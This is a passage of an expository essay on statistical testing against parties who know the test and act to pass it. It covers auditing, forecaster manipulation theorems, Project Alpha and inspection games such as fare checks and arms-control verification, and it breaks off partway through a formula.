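# Statistical inference against people who conceal what they are doing

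## The question and the statistics it rests on

A statistical test compares what an investigator has observed with what chance alone would produce if nothing were wrong. Statisticians developed the standard tests largely on material that has no stake in the result, such as field plots, factory parts and batches of beer. Tax offices, sports federations, arms inspectors and journal editors now use the same tests on people who want to pass. The observed party is the person, firm, state or system whose conduct is being tested, and the tester is whoever designs the test and draws the conclusion. The question is how much the tester can still infer when the observed party knows the test and acts to pass it. Such behaviour breaks the good-faith assumption, which is that the source of the data does not choose its behaviour in light of the test.

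### An auditor and a bookkeeper

Suppose that a company pays several thousand invoices of $1,000 or more each year. A delivery note should stand behind every one of them, though honest clerks misfile about one note in a hundred. The auditor has published her test. She draws sixty of these invoices at random, asks for the delivery notes, and flags the company if three or more are missing. The bookkeeper has read it. (The case is invented; the probabilities follow from the binomial formula.)

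Her null hypothesis is that nothing is wrong, in which case 1 per cent of the notes are missing. The alternative is that the bookkeeper has been paying suppliers who do not exist, which has raised the share of missing notes to, say, 10 per cent. The false-alarm probability, α, is the chance that the test flags an innocent company, here 2.2 per cent. The miss probability, β, is the chance that it passes a guilty one, here 5.3 per cent. The detection probability is 1 − β, or 94.7 per cent.

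Auditors call the same two errors "incorrect rejection" and "incorrect acceptance", the terms used in *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American listed companies. The board reasons that a false alarm mostly takes up time, because further checks would ordinarily clear the company, while a miss defeats the purpose of the audit.

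The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a result is if the party is guilty than if it is innocent. A flag has probability 0.947 under the alternative and 0.022 under the null, a ratio of about 42. A pass has a ratio of about 1/18, so it counts for innocence, and fairly heavily. The auditor can also work from the raw count. Each missing note multiplies the ratio by 10 (0.10 divided by 0.01), and each note she finds multiplies it by 10/11 (0.90 divided by 0.99), so that k missing notes give

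10ᵏ × (10/11)⁶⁰⁻ᵏ.

This ratio is 0.4 when two notes are missing and 4.4 when three are. The threshold is three because that is the smallest count that is more probable from a thief than from an honest clerk.

The test works well against a careless thief, but the figure of 94.7 per cent assumes one particular way of stealing. If the bookkeeper steals so that only 2 per cent of the notes are missing, the same test flags him 12 per cent of the time. If he makes out every false invoice for $950, the auditor draws only from genuine invoices and flags him 2.2 per cent of the time, as often as she would flag an honest man. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 1, so she learns nothing about him from the sixty delivery notes.

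A larger sample helps detect the thin theft. If she samples six hundred invoices and resets the threshold to keep false alarms near 2 per cent, the probability of detection rises to about 54 per cent. But she would miss the $950 invoices even if she inspected every large invoice in the building. The PCAOB distinguishes "sampling risk", which shrinks as the sample grows, from "nonsampling risk", which includes choosing a procedure that could not have found the problem at any sample size. An observed party that knows the test will look for nonsampling risks to exploit.

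Someone who creates a false invoice may try to hide it from the auditor, whereas nobody is trying to hide a note misfiled by mistake. *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) fraud standard for accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, distinguishes fraud from error only by intention. It requires auditors to recognise that procedures which find errors may not find fraud. The IAASB also considers the risk of missing a fraud higher than the risk of missing an error. The risk is higher for fraud by management than for fraud by other employees, because managers can often alter the records or override the controls.

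### What the observed party knows

How far detection falls depends on which of roughly four levels of knowledge the bookkeeper has. He may know nothing of the test. He may know the general method (auditors match some invoices to delivery notes and allow a few missing notes) without the details. He may know the exact rule, including the $1,000 cut-off. Or he may see the data as they arrive, so that he learns which sixty invoices the auditor has pulled and has a night to print any missing notes.

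| What the bookkeeper knows | What he does | Chance of a flag | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Steals freely; 10% of notes missing | 94.7% | 0.05 |
| The general method | Steals thinly; 2% of notes missing | 12% | 0.90 |
| The exact rule | Keeps every false invoice under $1,000 | 2.2% | 1.00 |
| The sample itself | Forges the missing notes overnight | 0% | 1.02 |

In the last row, the bookkeeper sees the sample and replaces even the notes that his clerks misfiled by mistake. He is therefore more likely to pass than an innocent bookkeeper, which makes a clean result very slight evidence of guilt.

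A tester has to decide which row to assume, and cryptographers settled the corresponding question long ago. In *La Cryptographie Militaire*, Kerckhoffs (1883) set out six requirements for an army's cipher. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. This requirement covered the material part of the system, meaning its tables, dictionaries and machines, but not the key. Kerckhoffs reasoned that an army has to issue this material to many people, and any engagement in which one of them takes part may give it away. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring states could copy.

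Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern form of the principle as a requirement that security depend only on the choice of keys and that designers treat everything else as public knowledge. The mathematician Claude Shannon put it more curtly: "the enemy knows the system". Designers should assume this, but the principle does not oblige them to publish their systems. Petitcolas draws a wider lesson from Kerckhoffs's second and third requirements, that any secret is a place where a system may break, so a designer should have few secrets and be able to replace them easily. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, think that people who quote the principle often forget that secrets should be easy to replace.

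By that standard the $1,000 cut-off is a poor secret even if the auditor never publishes it. It stays the same from year to year, everyone who has worked for her firm knows it, and the bookkeeper could guess it from the invoices she asked for last time. The random draw of sixty is a good secret, because she makes a new one at each audit and knowing an old one doesn't help the bookkeeper. Where a test has to serve as evidence, another reason to assume an informed opponent is that hostile expert witnesses will examine any such mechanism in open court, as Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) point out in *On The Limits of Steganography*.

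The auditor can use Kerckhoffs's principle only to decide what to assume, which is that her opponent knows everything about the test except the draw. A good cipher stays secure when the enemy knows everything except the key, but her test fails against the $950 invoices even if the draw stays secret.

### Whether it helps to see the data

Broadly, an adaptive adversary chooses what to do after learning the test or seeing the data, and an oblivious adversary chooses without that knowledge. The theorems use a narrower distinction, in which both adversaries know the test and the distribution the data come from. The oblivious adversary must commit to his tampering before the sample is drawn, whereas the adaptive adversary sees the sample first.

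An adversary can benefit greatly from seeing the data before altering them. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples* (Smirnov, 2024) considers a set of numbers from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and an adversary who must move every number up or down by a fixed amount a. If he chooses the directions without seeing the numbers, they spread out, and the sum of their squares reveals the change; for a = 0.5, a thousand observations are ample. If he sees the numbers first, he can choose the directions so that the altered set also looks like a standard normal sample. Smirnov's formulas then imply that, at the same a = 0.5, the false-alarm and miss probabilities of any test add up to more than 0.99 even with a million observations, when a coin toss would give a total of 1. Knowing the tester's rule barely helps this adversary, since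 data that match the innocent pattern pass every rule equally well.

Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, asked whether adaptive adversaries are strictly stronger in general than oblivious ones when both are allowed the same kind of tampering. They clearly are against a badly chosen test, such as one that accepts a long run of fair coin tosses only if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. An oblivious adversary can hardly change this test's chance of accepting, while an adaptive one, who sees the tosses, can make it accept by changing at most fifty of them. The useful question is therefore whether the tester can always repair the test. Blanc and colleagues showed that "statistical query" methods, which use the data only through estimated averages, need no repair. They also showed that every method can be repaired when the adversary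 can only add points. In this repair, the tester collects a much larger sample, lets the adversary tamper with it, and then runs the original test on a small random part. They conjectured that the same repair works for every kind of tampering, and Blanc and Valiant (2024) proved it in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*.

The auditor can repair her test by choosing her random sample after the bookkeeper has lost the chance to forge notes. Suppose he can forge twenty in a night. If he knows which sixty invoices she will check, he can replace all of the roughly six missing notes. Suppose instead that she collects the notes behind 3,000 invoices and only then picks sixty. About 300 notes are missing, so twenty forgeries make little difference, and her chance of catching him goes from zero back up to about 93 per cent. Blanc and Valiant conclude that hiding a dataset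 from an adversary adds little robustness compared with leaving it public.

Their result does not contradict Smirnov's. Smirnov's adversary needs to see each number only to decide what to do with that number, so he could write his rule for every possible value in advance. Blanc and Valiant would count such a rule as oblivious.

The repair requires more data. Blanc and Valiant prove that for a test that needs n observations, it is enough to have a sample of order n⁴ multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the number of values to which the adversary can change a data point. Some increase is unavoidable. In *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) studied tests of whether a many-dimensional normal distribution is centred on zero, and found that an adaptive adversary forces the tester to use strictly more data over a wide range of cases. This is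 because an adversary who has seen the genuine points can align his own with their sum, while points chosen without seeing them lie almost at right angles to it. Where the data can take infinitely many values, the equivalence can fail completely. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) built a learning problem, which they describe as somewhat contrived, that a learner can solve against an oblivious adversary who adds points but not against an adaptive one, however much data the learner has.

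The auditor's problem, choosing between two known distributions, is one of the easier ones. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) shows that a tester needs about as many observations against an adaptive adversary who can corrupt a given share of the data as against an oblivious one who can corrupt a very slightly larger share. But for some pairs of distributions, a very slight increase in that share multiplies the data required many times over, and a test designed for slightly too little corruption can fail completely, with its two error probabilities adding up to nearly 1. The tester therefore needs a good idea of how much of the data the adversary can corrupt.

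The weak point in applying these theorems to the bookkeeper is that they all assume the adversary can make only limited changes to data that somebody else generated honestly, whereas the bookkeeper writes the whole ledger. He has limits too, since the bank statements come from the bank and forgery takes time, but the theorems don't specify them, so the auditor has to find out what they are.

### Three views

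One view is that inference fails without good faith, because a party that knows the test can make guilty conduct produce innocent-looking data. A second is that inference still works, provided that the tester designs the test against the best evasion, meaning the way of offending that gains the most for a party that knows the test, and reports the probability of detecting that evasion rather than an easier one. A third, more modest view is that known tests catch some offenders and force the rest to steal less or go to more trouble.

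The disagreement is over three points. The first is what an observed party can hide. The $950 invoices escape the auditor's sample, but the money has still left the bank. The second is whether the observed party can tell when a test is under way, since a bookkeeper who can recognise an audit has to be honest only while it lasts. The last is what a clean result shows. In the table above, the same pass is strong evidence of innocence in the top row and no evidence in the third, and the auditor cannot tell from the pass which row she is in.

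## The view that inference fails without good faith

The sceptical view rests on a contrast between two kinds of opponent, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener drew in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). Wiener pictured the scientist as playing a game against disorder, and asked which of two devils the opponent was. The Manichaean devil wants to win, so he bluffs, keeps his policy secret, and changes it when he sees that someone has begun to work it out. The Augustinian devil is only a name for the scientist's own weakness. His policy may take great effort to uncover, but he never changes it just to cause more confusion. Wiener thought physicists face the Augustinian devil, and he took Einstein's remark that God is subtle but not mean as a serious claim about scientific method.

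The two opponents call for different habits. A physicist has all the time she needs to fail and try again, so the quality of her work depends on her best moments. A chess player's results depend on his worst moments, because an alert opponent will punish a single mistake. Wiener thought some naivety was right for science, since a researcher who behaved like a detective would spend most of her time guarding against tricks that nobody was playing. He also thought it made scientists easy to fool in war and politics.

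A sceptic can argue from another remark of Wiener's that inference against a Manichaean opponent is impossible, though Wiener did not draw that conclusion himself. He wrote that science depends on faith that nature obeys laws, which no amount of evidence can prove. He compared a world without laws to the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen keeps changing the rules. A tester who faces a well-informed opponent is in much the same position. Any regularity she finds in his conduct may be one he meant her to find, and he can drop it once she relies on it.

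### Where ordinary inference needs good faith

The good-faith assumption requires less than honesty. A grocer whose scale adds 5 per cent to every weight is cheating his customers, but an inspector can measure the error and correct for it. The assumption fails only if the grocer switches to an accurate scale when the inspector arrives. Ordinary statistical inference relies on good faith in at least three places.

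One is that the data do not depend on the test. A statistician calculates α and β from distributions that she assumes are the same whatever test she chooses. If the people she observes react to the test, the distributions depend on her choice. She can then learn little about people who know of the test from error rates she measured on people who had never heard of it. This is how the bookkeeper escaped the auditor, although the auditor's sample and arithmetic had not changed.

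Statisticians also assume that errors are random, so that they tend to cancel. If a hundred readings are each off by about 10 units in random directions, their average is off by about 1. If someone has pushed all hundred readings up by 10 units, the average is off by 10, and it would still be off by 10 with a million readings pushed up the same way.

Missing data cause similar trouble. Suppose the auditor asks for sixty delivery notes and the bookkeeper produces fifty-four, explaining that the other six are at the warehouse. If the six are missing by chance, she can test the fifty-four and lose only a little power. But if the bookkeeper is stealing and 10 per cent of the invoices have no delivery note, about six of the sixty notes will not exist, and those are the ones he will say are at the warehouse. The fifty-four he produces will all be in order. They would look much the same if the six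 were missing by chance, so she cannot tell from them why the six are missing.

A tester who wants to check whether the source of her data is acting in good faith faces a general difficulty, because the same source supplies the data she would use for the check. She needs some information that the source does not control.

### Project Alpha

The stage magician James Randi showed how far a seemingly cooperative subject can mislead competent scientists. In 1979, Washington University in St Louis set up a laboratory for psychical research under the physicist Peter Phillips, with $500,000 from the aircraft manufacturer James McDonnell. Two teenage conjurors, Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards, volunteered as psychics. They were working with Randi, who called the hoax Project Alpha and revealed it to the press in January 1983. Most of the details come from Randi, who had an interest in making the laboratory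 look gullible.

Randi's design gave the researchers a fair chance. He wrote to Phillips at the start with a list of precautions, such as not letting the subjects take control of the experiment, and offered to help. He also told Shaw and Edwards to confess if anyone asked them directly whether they were cheating, but by his account nobody asked.

Many of the tricks were simple. In the spoon-bending tests, the researchers measured each spoon before and after the session and identified it by a paper tag on a loop of string. Shaw and Edwards swapped the tags. The second measurement then differed from the first because it was of a different spoon, and the researchers recorded a bend. Their measurements were accurate, but they had assumed that any mix-up of labels would be an accident.

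In 1981, after criticism from Randi and others, Phillips tightened the protocol to guard against cheating, and the two psychics could do almost nothing. So the case supports the sceptic only in part. Despite a written warning, two teenagers fooled trained researchers, but only while the researchers treated them like a piece of apparatus. To show that inference fails, and not just careless inference, the sceptic needs a case in which no tightening would help. Economists and statisticians have found one in the testing of forecasters.

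### The calibration test

Suppose that a forecaster announces each day the probability that it will rain tomorrow. No single day can prove him wrong, since rain after a forecast of 25 per cent is unlikely but possible. A common solution is to test whether he is calibrated, which means that it rains on about 25 per cent of the days for which he said 25 per cent, on about 70 per cent of the days for which he said 70 per cent, and so on. The calibration score measures how far he is from this:

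K = Σ (n(p)/T) × |r(p) − p|,

where T is the number of days, n(p) is the number of days on which he forecast p, r(p) is the share of those days on which it rained, and the sum runs over all the forecasts he used. A score of zero is perfect. Some authors square the gaps, which makes little difference here.

The test is useful against people who are not trying to beat it. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic pundits. Optimists gave probabilities of 65 per cent to happy outcomes that happened 15 per cent of the time, and pessimists gave 70 per cent to disasters that happened 12 per cent of the time.

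A good calibration score does not show that a forecaster knows much. In an example from *Calibeating*, by Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100 per cent chance of rain before each wet day and 0 per cent before each dry one. Another gives 50 per cent every day. Both have a perfect calibration score, but only the first would help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

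A forecaster can also earn a good score on purpose. A weaker test requires only that his average forecast match the overall share of wet days. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a rule that passes this test without any knowledge of the weather to come. The forecaster says 100 per cent whenever his average forecast so far is too low, 0 per cent whenever it is too high, and 50 per cent when it is exactly right. After the first day, this means forecasting the previous day's weather. The total of the forecasts never differs from the number of wet days by more than half a day, so after a hundred days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the share of wet days.

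The full calibration test looks much harder to cheat, because the forecaster has to be right separately for each probability he uses. No fixed rule can be sure of passing. A rainmaker who controls the weather and knows the forecaster's rule can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50 per cent and keep it dry otherwise, so that every forecast misses by at least 50 percentage points. But Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that by randomising, a forecaster can get his score as close to zero as he likes, whatever the weather.

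Randomising helps because the rainmaker has to choose tomorrow's weather before he sees the result of the forecaster's draw. If the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between forecasts of 45 and 55 per cent, the rainmaker cannot arrange for the wet days to fall on the lower forecast. According to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), this result was so unexpected that several journals rejected the paper because they thought it could not be true. The paper was published seven years after its first version.

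### The proof

Hart found a short proof in 1995. It treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster, who wants a low calibration score, and a rainmaker, who wants a high one.

The first step makes the game finite by having it last 1,000 days and limiting the forecaster to ten possible forecasts: 5 per cent, 15 per cent, and so on up to 95 per cent. Each player then has an enormous but finite number of strategies. Either player may also use a mixed strategy, which means choosing among his strategies at random with fixed odds. Both may remember everything that has happened so far.

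In the second step, suppose that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's mixed strategy. He can then work out the probability of rain tomorrow, given everything that has happened, and he announces it rounded to the nearest of his ten forecasts. Rounding worsens his score by at most 5 percentage points. Luck also worsens it, because it will not rain on exactly the expected share of days. Hart shows that with N forecasts and T days, luck worsens the score by at most ½√(N/T) on average, which is another 5 points for ten forecasts and 1,000 days. His expected score is therefore at most 10 points.

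The third step removes the assumption that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy. So far, the proof has shown that for every strategy of the rainmaker there is a reply that scores 10 points or better, but the forecaster needs a single strategy that does so against every rainmaker. The second claim doesn't generally follow from the first. As Hart puts it, every child has a mother, but there is no mother of all children. In a finite game with mixed strategies, however, it does follow, by the minimax theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. So the forecaster can randomise in a way that gives him an expected score of at most 10 points whatever the weather.

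The same calculation gives an expected error of at most 1/N after N³ days. Reducing the expected error to 5 percentage points therefore takes at most 8,000 days, or about twenty-two years of daily forecasts. The proof shows only that such a strategy exists, but other authors have since given explicit ones.

A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still pass if the tester checks calibration on more patterns, such as wet days that follow two dry ones, even-numbered days, or days on which the forecast had just risen. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem of Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra which shows that the forecaster can randomise so as to satisfy, in the long run, every check on any list that could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Such a list could include every check that a computer program could carry out.

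### From calibration to every finite test

The proof relied only on the fact that a forecaster who knew the true probabilities could pass the calibration test by announcing them, and any reasonable test has that property. A test is safe if an innocent party, here a true expert, passes it almost surely in every environment that the tester thinks possible. It is manipulable if someone with no relevant knowledge can pass it with high probability whatever happens. In 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni proved that safe tests are manipulable if they reach a verdict within a fixed number of days. If such a test passes a true expert with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever process generates the data, then an ignorant forecaster can also pass it with probability 1 − ε.

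Sandroni's theorem covered tests that evaluate only the forecasts the expert actually makes each day. A tester could also ask the expert for a complete theory at the start, giving the probability of rain after every possible run of weather, including runs that never happen. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, showed that this does not help her within any fixed period. The ignorant expert can choose a theory at random, with odds that depend on her test, and pass with a probability as close to 1 − ε as he likes.

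The proof again treats testing as a game, but now the rainmaker chooses a probability distribution over all possible runs of weather. An expert who knew that distribution could announce it and pass with probability 1 − ε, because the test is safe. Choosing among several distributions at random would not help the rainmaker, since a lottery over distributions is itself a distribution, which the expert could announce instead. An expert who knew the rainmaker's strategy would therefore always have a winning reply. An extension of the minimax theorem to infinite games then implies that the expert has a single random strategy that works against every run of weather.

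The false-alarm probability is at most ε, and the theorem shows that the probability of detecting the best evasion is hardly any larger. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, as it did when the bookkeeper wrote every false invoice for $950. The auditor could have responded by lowering her cut-off, but here the expert will find a way to pass any safe test the tester chooses.

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, illustrate the logic with an example from Olszewski and Sandroni. An urn holds balls of five colours. Someone who claims to be an expert receives a fee for naming a colour that will not come up, and pays a fine of $1,000 if it does. A real expert, who knows what is in the urn, will name the rarest colour. His hardest case is when the colours are equally common, because he will then be wrong one time in five and will need a fee of at least $200 to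 make the job worthwhile. But an ignorant person who names a colour at random is also wrong one time in five, whatever the urn contains. Any terms that the expert would accept in his hardest case are therefore always worth accepting for an impostor too.

A theory can pass a test while giving the tester almost no new information. Pomatto (2019), in *Testable Forecasts*, considers a tester who compares the expert's theory with a benchmark theory of her own and passes him if the weather that occurs was more probable under his theory than under hers. An impostor who knows nothing about the weather can copy her theory, pick one possible run of weather at random, declare it impossible, and slightly raise the probability of all the others to compensate. He fails only if the run he ruled out occurs. Over ten days there are 1,024 possible runs, so he passes at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

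### Ways out, and what they cost

A tester can escape these theorems by giving up one of their assumptions, but choosing the test at random gains her nothing if the impostor knows the odds. Foster and Vohra argue that a random draw from safe tests is itself a safe test, and that an impostor can treat a secret test as a random draw from known tests. In the audit, by contrast, the random draw of invoices was the auditor's best secret.

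The impostor does need to know the tester's odds, or guess them correctly. Olszewski and Sandroni describe a two-day game in which the tester and the impostor choose simultaneously and the test need only pass a true expert three-eighths of the time. If the impostor anticipates the tester's odds, he can pass with a probability close to three-eighths, but if she anticipates his, she can limit that probability to a quarter. Secrecy therefore helps the tester only while she is harder to predict than the impostor, which is a poor thing to rely on by Kerckhoffs's standard.

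A tester with unlimited time and the expert's complete theory can do better. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg were the first to show that a safe test of this kind can be proof against impostors, and Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) constructed one in *A nonmanipulable test*. Such tests have to use forecasts about events that have not happened. On Monday, for example, a test may penalize a theory for forecasting that rain on Tuesday would make rain on Wednesday certain. In their paper on future-independent tests, Olszewski and Sandroni prove that no test can be safe, proof against impostors, and based only on the forecasts that the expert makes along the way, though any two of these properties are compatible.

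Even an infinite record does not help tests that use only the forecasts made along the way. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, proved this for every test that is a Borel function, which includes more or less any rule one could write down. Some tests outside that class can defeat the impostor, but Shmaya's proof that they exist relies on the axiom of choice, so it gives the tester no rule to apply.

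A test that demands complete theories excludes an honest forecaster who knows tomorrow's odds but not next year's. There is also no limit on how long the tester may have to wait, because the impostor can choose any number of days in advance and be nearly sure of surviving that long. The guarantee that he will eventually fail is also limited. However he randomises, he fails on a set of possible weather histories that is large in a topological sense. But Olszewski and Sandroni show that, for any probability distribution over histories named beforehand, he can arrange to pass on a set of histories whose probability is as near to 1 as he wishes. A tester who has any definite expectation about the weather should therefore expect the impostor to pass.

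A less demanding solution is to restrict the theories that an expert may put forward. If the tester is sure that one of two theories is true, and they predict clearly different data, an impostor has to guess between them. However he guesses, at least one of the two theories, if true, would make him fail at least about half the time. With a thousand clearly different theories, he could not be sure of passing more than about one time in a thousand. Pomatto turns this idea into an exact condition. A test that rarely fails a true expert and that no impostor can count on passing exists if and only if some weighted average of the permitted theories makes predictions very different from those of every single permitted theory.

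Pomatto also shows which test to use. The tester imagines a forecaster who starts with those weights and updates them as the data come in. She passes the expert only if his theory gave the data a higher probability, by a suitable margin, than the imaginary forecaster did. For a given amount of data and a given false-alarm probability, some test of this likelihood-ratio form is at least as hard to manipulate as any other.

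Restricting the permitted theories does not always defeat the impostor. Olszewski and Sandroni found that he still wins if the permitted theories are exchangeable, meaning that the order of wet and dry days does not affect the probability. He loses if the tester excludes theories whose forecasts stay too close to 50 per cent. This leaves a very wide range of theories, but an honest expert forecasting something that behaves like a coin toss will fail. The tester relies on her knowledge of what the world might be like, and if she is wrong, her test is no longer safe.

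This response considerably weakens the sceptic's argument, because the theorems assume a tester who will accept any account of the data. As Pomatto points out, few people in economics or statistics are so open-minded, and most studies begin by assuming a particular model with a few unknown quantities. The sceptic can rightly reply that such models are often wrong, but this is a weaker objection than the claim that no test could work.

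The tester may also have a prior, which is a view about how likely different probabilities of rain are before she hears any forecast. Silva (2020), in *An informational Ponzi-scheme*, gives an example in which the usefulness of a test depends on the prior. An expert who forecasts a 50 per cent chance of rain or more passes if it rains, and one who forecasts less passes if it stays dry. The test is useless in the worst case, when the true chance is exactly 50 per cent, because a true expert and an impostor who picks his forecast at random each pass half the time. But if the true chance of rain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, a true expert passes three-quarters of the time on average, while the impostor still passes half the time. An impostor is then twice as likely to fail as an expert. Over a hundred days, if each day's chance of rain is drawn independently, the expert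 would pass about seventy-five times and the impostor about fifty.

This conclusion depends on the prior being right. In a place where the chance of rain is always close to 50 per cent, the true expert would also pass about fifty times, and the tester would take him for a fraud. A prior also helps to separate good forecasts from bad ones without showing where the good ones came from. According to Silva, the oracle at Delphi may have given good advice because well-informed people travelled there to consult it and told the priests what they knew. Under certain conditions, an expert with no special gift can keep his reputation for ever in this way, because his clients supply the information that makes his predictions come true.

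Comparing rival experts avoids the need for an absolute standard. Pomatto describes a test by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that ranks two forecasters by the probability each gave to what happened. The test relies on at least one of them being informed, because if both are impostors, one will still rank higher.

The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome (with rain as 1 and no rain as 0), also needs a comparison. Foster and Hart recommend it over the calibration score for identifying expertise because it also rewards a forecaster for separating wet days from dry ones. In their example of alternating rain, the forecaster who knows the pattern scores 0 and the one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. But using the Brier score as a pass mark brings back the original problem. When rain is a coin toss, a true expert can do no better than 0.25 on average,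 so a safe test has to accept a score of 0.25. Anyone can get exactly that score, whatever the weather, by saying 50 per cent every day.

Whitmeyer and Zhang propose paying the expert to learn. In their example there are two possible outcomes, and the expert receives a fee of 250 but is fined 600 if he rules out the outcome that occurs. An impostor who guesses expects to lose 50. A true expert starts out no better informed, but he can spend 50 on a study that is right three times in four. He then pays the fine only a quarter of the time and expects to gain 50, so only the true expert accepts the contract. The scheme works only if the true expert can learn more at a reasonable price, the impostor cannot, and the impostor judges the contract by its worst case. If the impostor has beliefs of his own that the tester does not know, no contract is certain to keep him out while attracting every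 true expert.

### False claims and hidden acts

The theorems concern people who pretend to know something and have only their ignorance to conceal. Such an impostor does not need the weather to turn out in any particular way, and he can announce one theory as easily as another. He only wants to pass the test, whereas the bookkeeper also wants to keep the money.

This changes the proof at its central step. The impostor wins because there is always some announcement that would pass, the true one, and the minimax theorem lets him do about as well without knowing what it is. The bookkeeper also knows a way to pass any safe test, which is to stop stealing, but then he gains nothing. The theorem therefore does not show how much he can steal and still pass, which is the question studied in the theory of inspection games.

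The forecaster's tester has to be fair to a true expert whatever the weather, so she can rule out almost nothing in advance, whereas the auditor knows roughly what an honest company's records look like and can flag any company whose records depart far enough from that pattern.

The sceptic's argument also applies to hidden acts when the offender can produce innocent-looking data without giving anything up. The $950 invoices meet this condition if the auditor looks only at the delivery notes, since the bookkeeper then needs to do only some extra paperwork. Certain kinds of secret message meet it too. The invoices no longer meet it if the auditor also reads the bank statements, because the bookkeeper can make those look innocent only by leaving the money where it is. Shaw and Edwards made a false claim like the impostor's, but they had to support it with bent spoons. For that they needed access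 to the spoons and their tags, and once Phillips had taken this away, nothing they could say would replace it.

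## The view that a test can be designed against the best evasion

A tester can assume that the observed party knows her test and will choose the best evasion, and then look for the test that catches this opponent most often. Game theorists call this problem an inspection game. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, treat it as hypothesis testing, except that the inspected party can manipulate the data to hide an offence.

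The field grew out of arms control. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, wrote one of the first inspection games in 1962, when a ban on nuclear tests was under negotiation. According to *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996), measurement error played a smaller part in the early models. It became more important after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave inspectors the job of accounting for nuclear material.

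The sceptic's strongest results came from von Neumann's minimax theorem, but the theorem is just as useful to the tester. Once she has fixed the false-alarm probability, she wants to maximise the detection probability, and the offender wants to minimise it. Under mild conditions, the theorem implies that she can catch an offender who knows her test as often as she could if he had to announce his plan, including any randomising, before she chose the test. She may still catch him only rarely. She could catch the ignorant forecaster hardly more often than she would flag a true expert. She does better when the offender wants something he cannot take without leaving traces, such as eight kilograms of plutonium.

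### Fare dodgers

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with the ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. In July 1997 the city treasurer complained that the fines they collected covered only about half their cost. The best number of inspectors is somewhere between one and enough to check everybody. A single inspector would collect a great deal, because many passengers would travel without paying. If inspectors checked everybody, all the passengers would pay, and a large and expensive staff would collect no fines.

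Suppose the fare is €3, the fine is €60, and checking one passenger costs €1.20. The passenger decides whether to buy a ticket and the inspector decides whether to check him, each without knowing what the other will do. No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always checks, the passenger pays, but then she can save money by not checking. If she never checks, he stops paying, and then she would do better to check. In a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, both must therefore randomise, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between the two choices.

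A ticket costs the passenger €3, and dodging costs him €60 multiplied by the probability of a check. These are equal when

probability of a check = fare / fine = 3/60 = 5 per cent.

A check costs the inspector €1.20 and brings in €60 if the passenger has no ticket. She breaks even when

share of passengers dodging = cost of a check / fine = 1.20/60 = 2 per cent.

Doubling the fare would thus double the rate of checking but leave dodging at 2 per cent, because the rate of checking depends on what the passenger pays and the rate of dodging depends on what the company pays. Doubling the fine would halve both rates.

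Passengers know everything about this test except whether an inspector will check them today, yet the company can still hold dodging to a rate it can calculate. In equilibrium, the fines exactly cover the cost of the checks, but the treasurer found that they fell short. Avenhaus reports that the real figures for Munich roughly satisfied the formula for checks, and he suggests two reasons for the shortfall in fines. Habitual dodgers often recognised the inspectors before the inspectors reached them. The inspectors also took too little account of differences in how often, when and for how long passengers travelled.

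### Deterring a treaty violation

A transport company can live with 2 per cent of its passengers dodging, but a treaty on nuclear weapons needs something closer to full compliance. In Avenhaus's model of a treaty, a state gains d from a violation that inspectors miss and suffers a sanction b for one that they detect. Compliance is worth zero. If the miss probability is β, a violation is worth βd − (1 − β)b on average, and the state does better to comply when this is negative:

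β < b/(b + d) = 1/(1 + d/b).

If the gain equals the sanction, inspectors must catch more than half of all violations to deter them. That threshold rises to 90 per cent if the gain is nine times the sanction, and falls to 10 per cent if the sanction is nine times the gain. The auditor caught the thin theft 12 per cent of the time, so, leaving false alarms aside, she would deter it only if the bookkeeper's penalty were more than about seven times what he stole. In each case β must be the probability of missing the best evasion, because an average over all the ways of cheating would include many that no well-informed state would use.

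False alarms make compliance harder to secure. If the inspector is certain that the state will comply, verification can produce only false alarms, which she wants to avoid, so she would rather not verify. But then the state can violate the treaty safely. Certain compliance is therefore not an equilibrium when the two sides choose at the same time. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, find the same thing in a model of a nuclear plant, where an inspector who was sure of the operator's honesty would never raise an alarm.

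If the test is good enough to deter a state that is sure of facing it, the simultaneous game settles at a probability of violation q, given by

1/q = 1 + (g/e) × (1 − β)/α,

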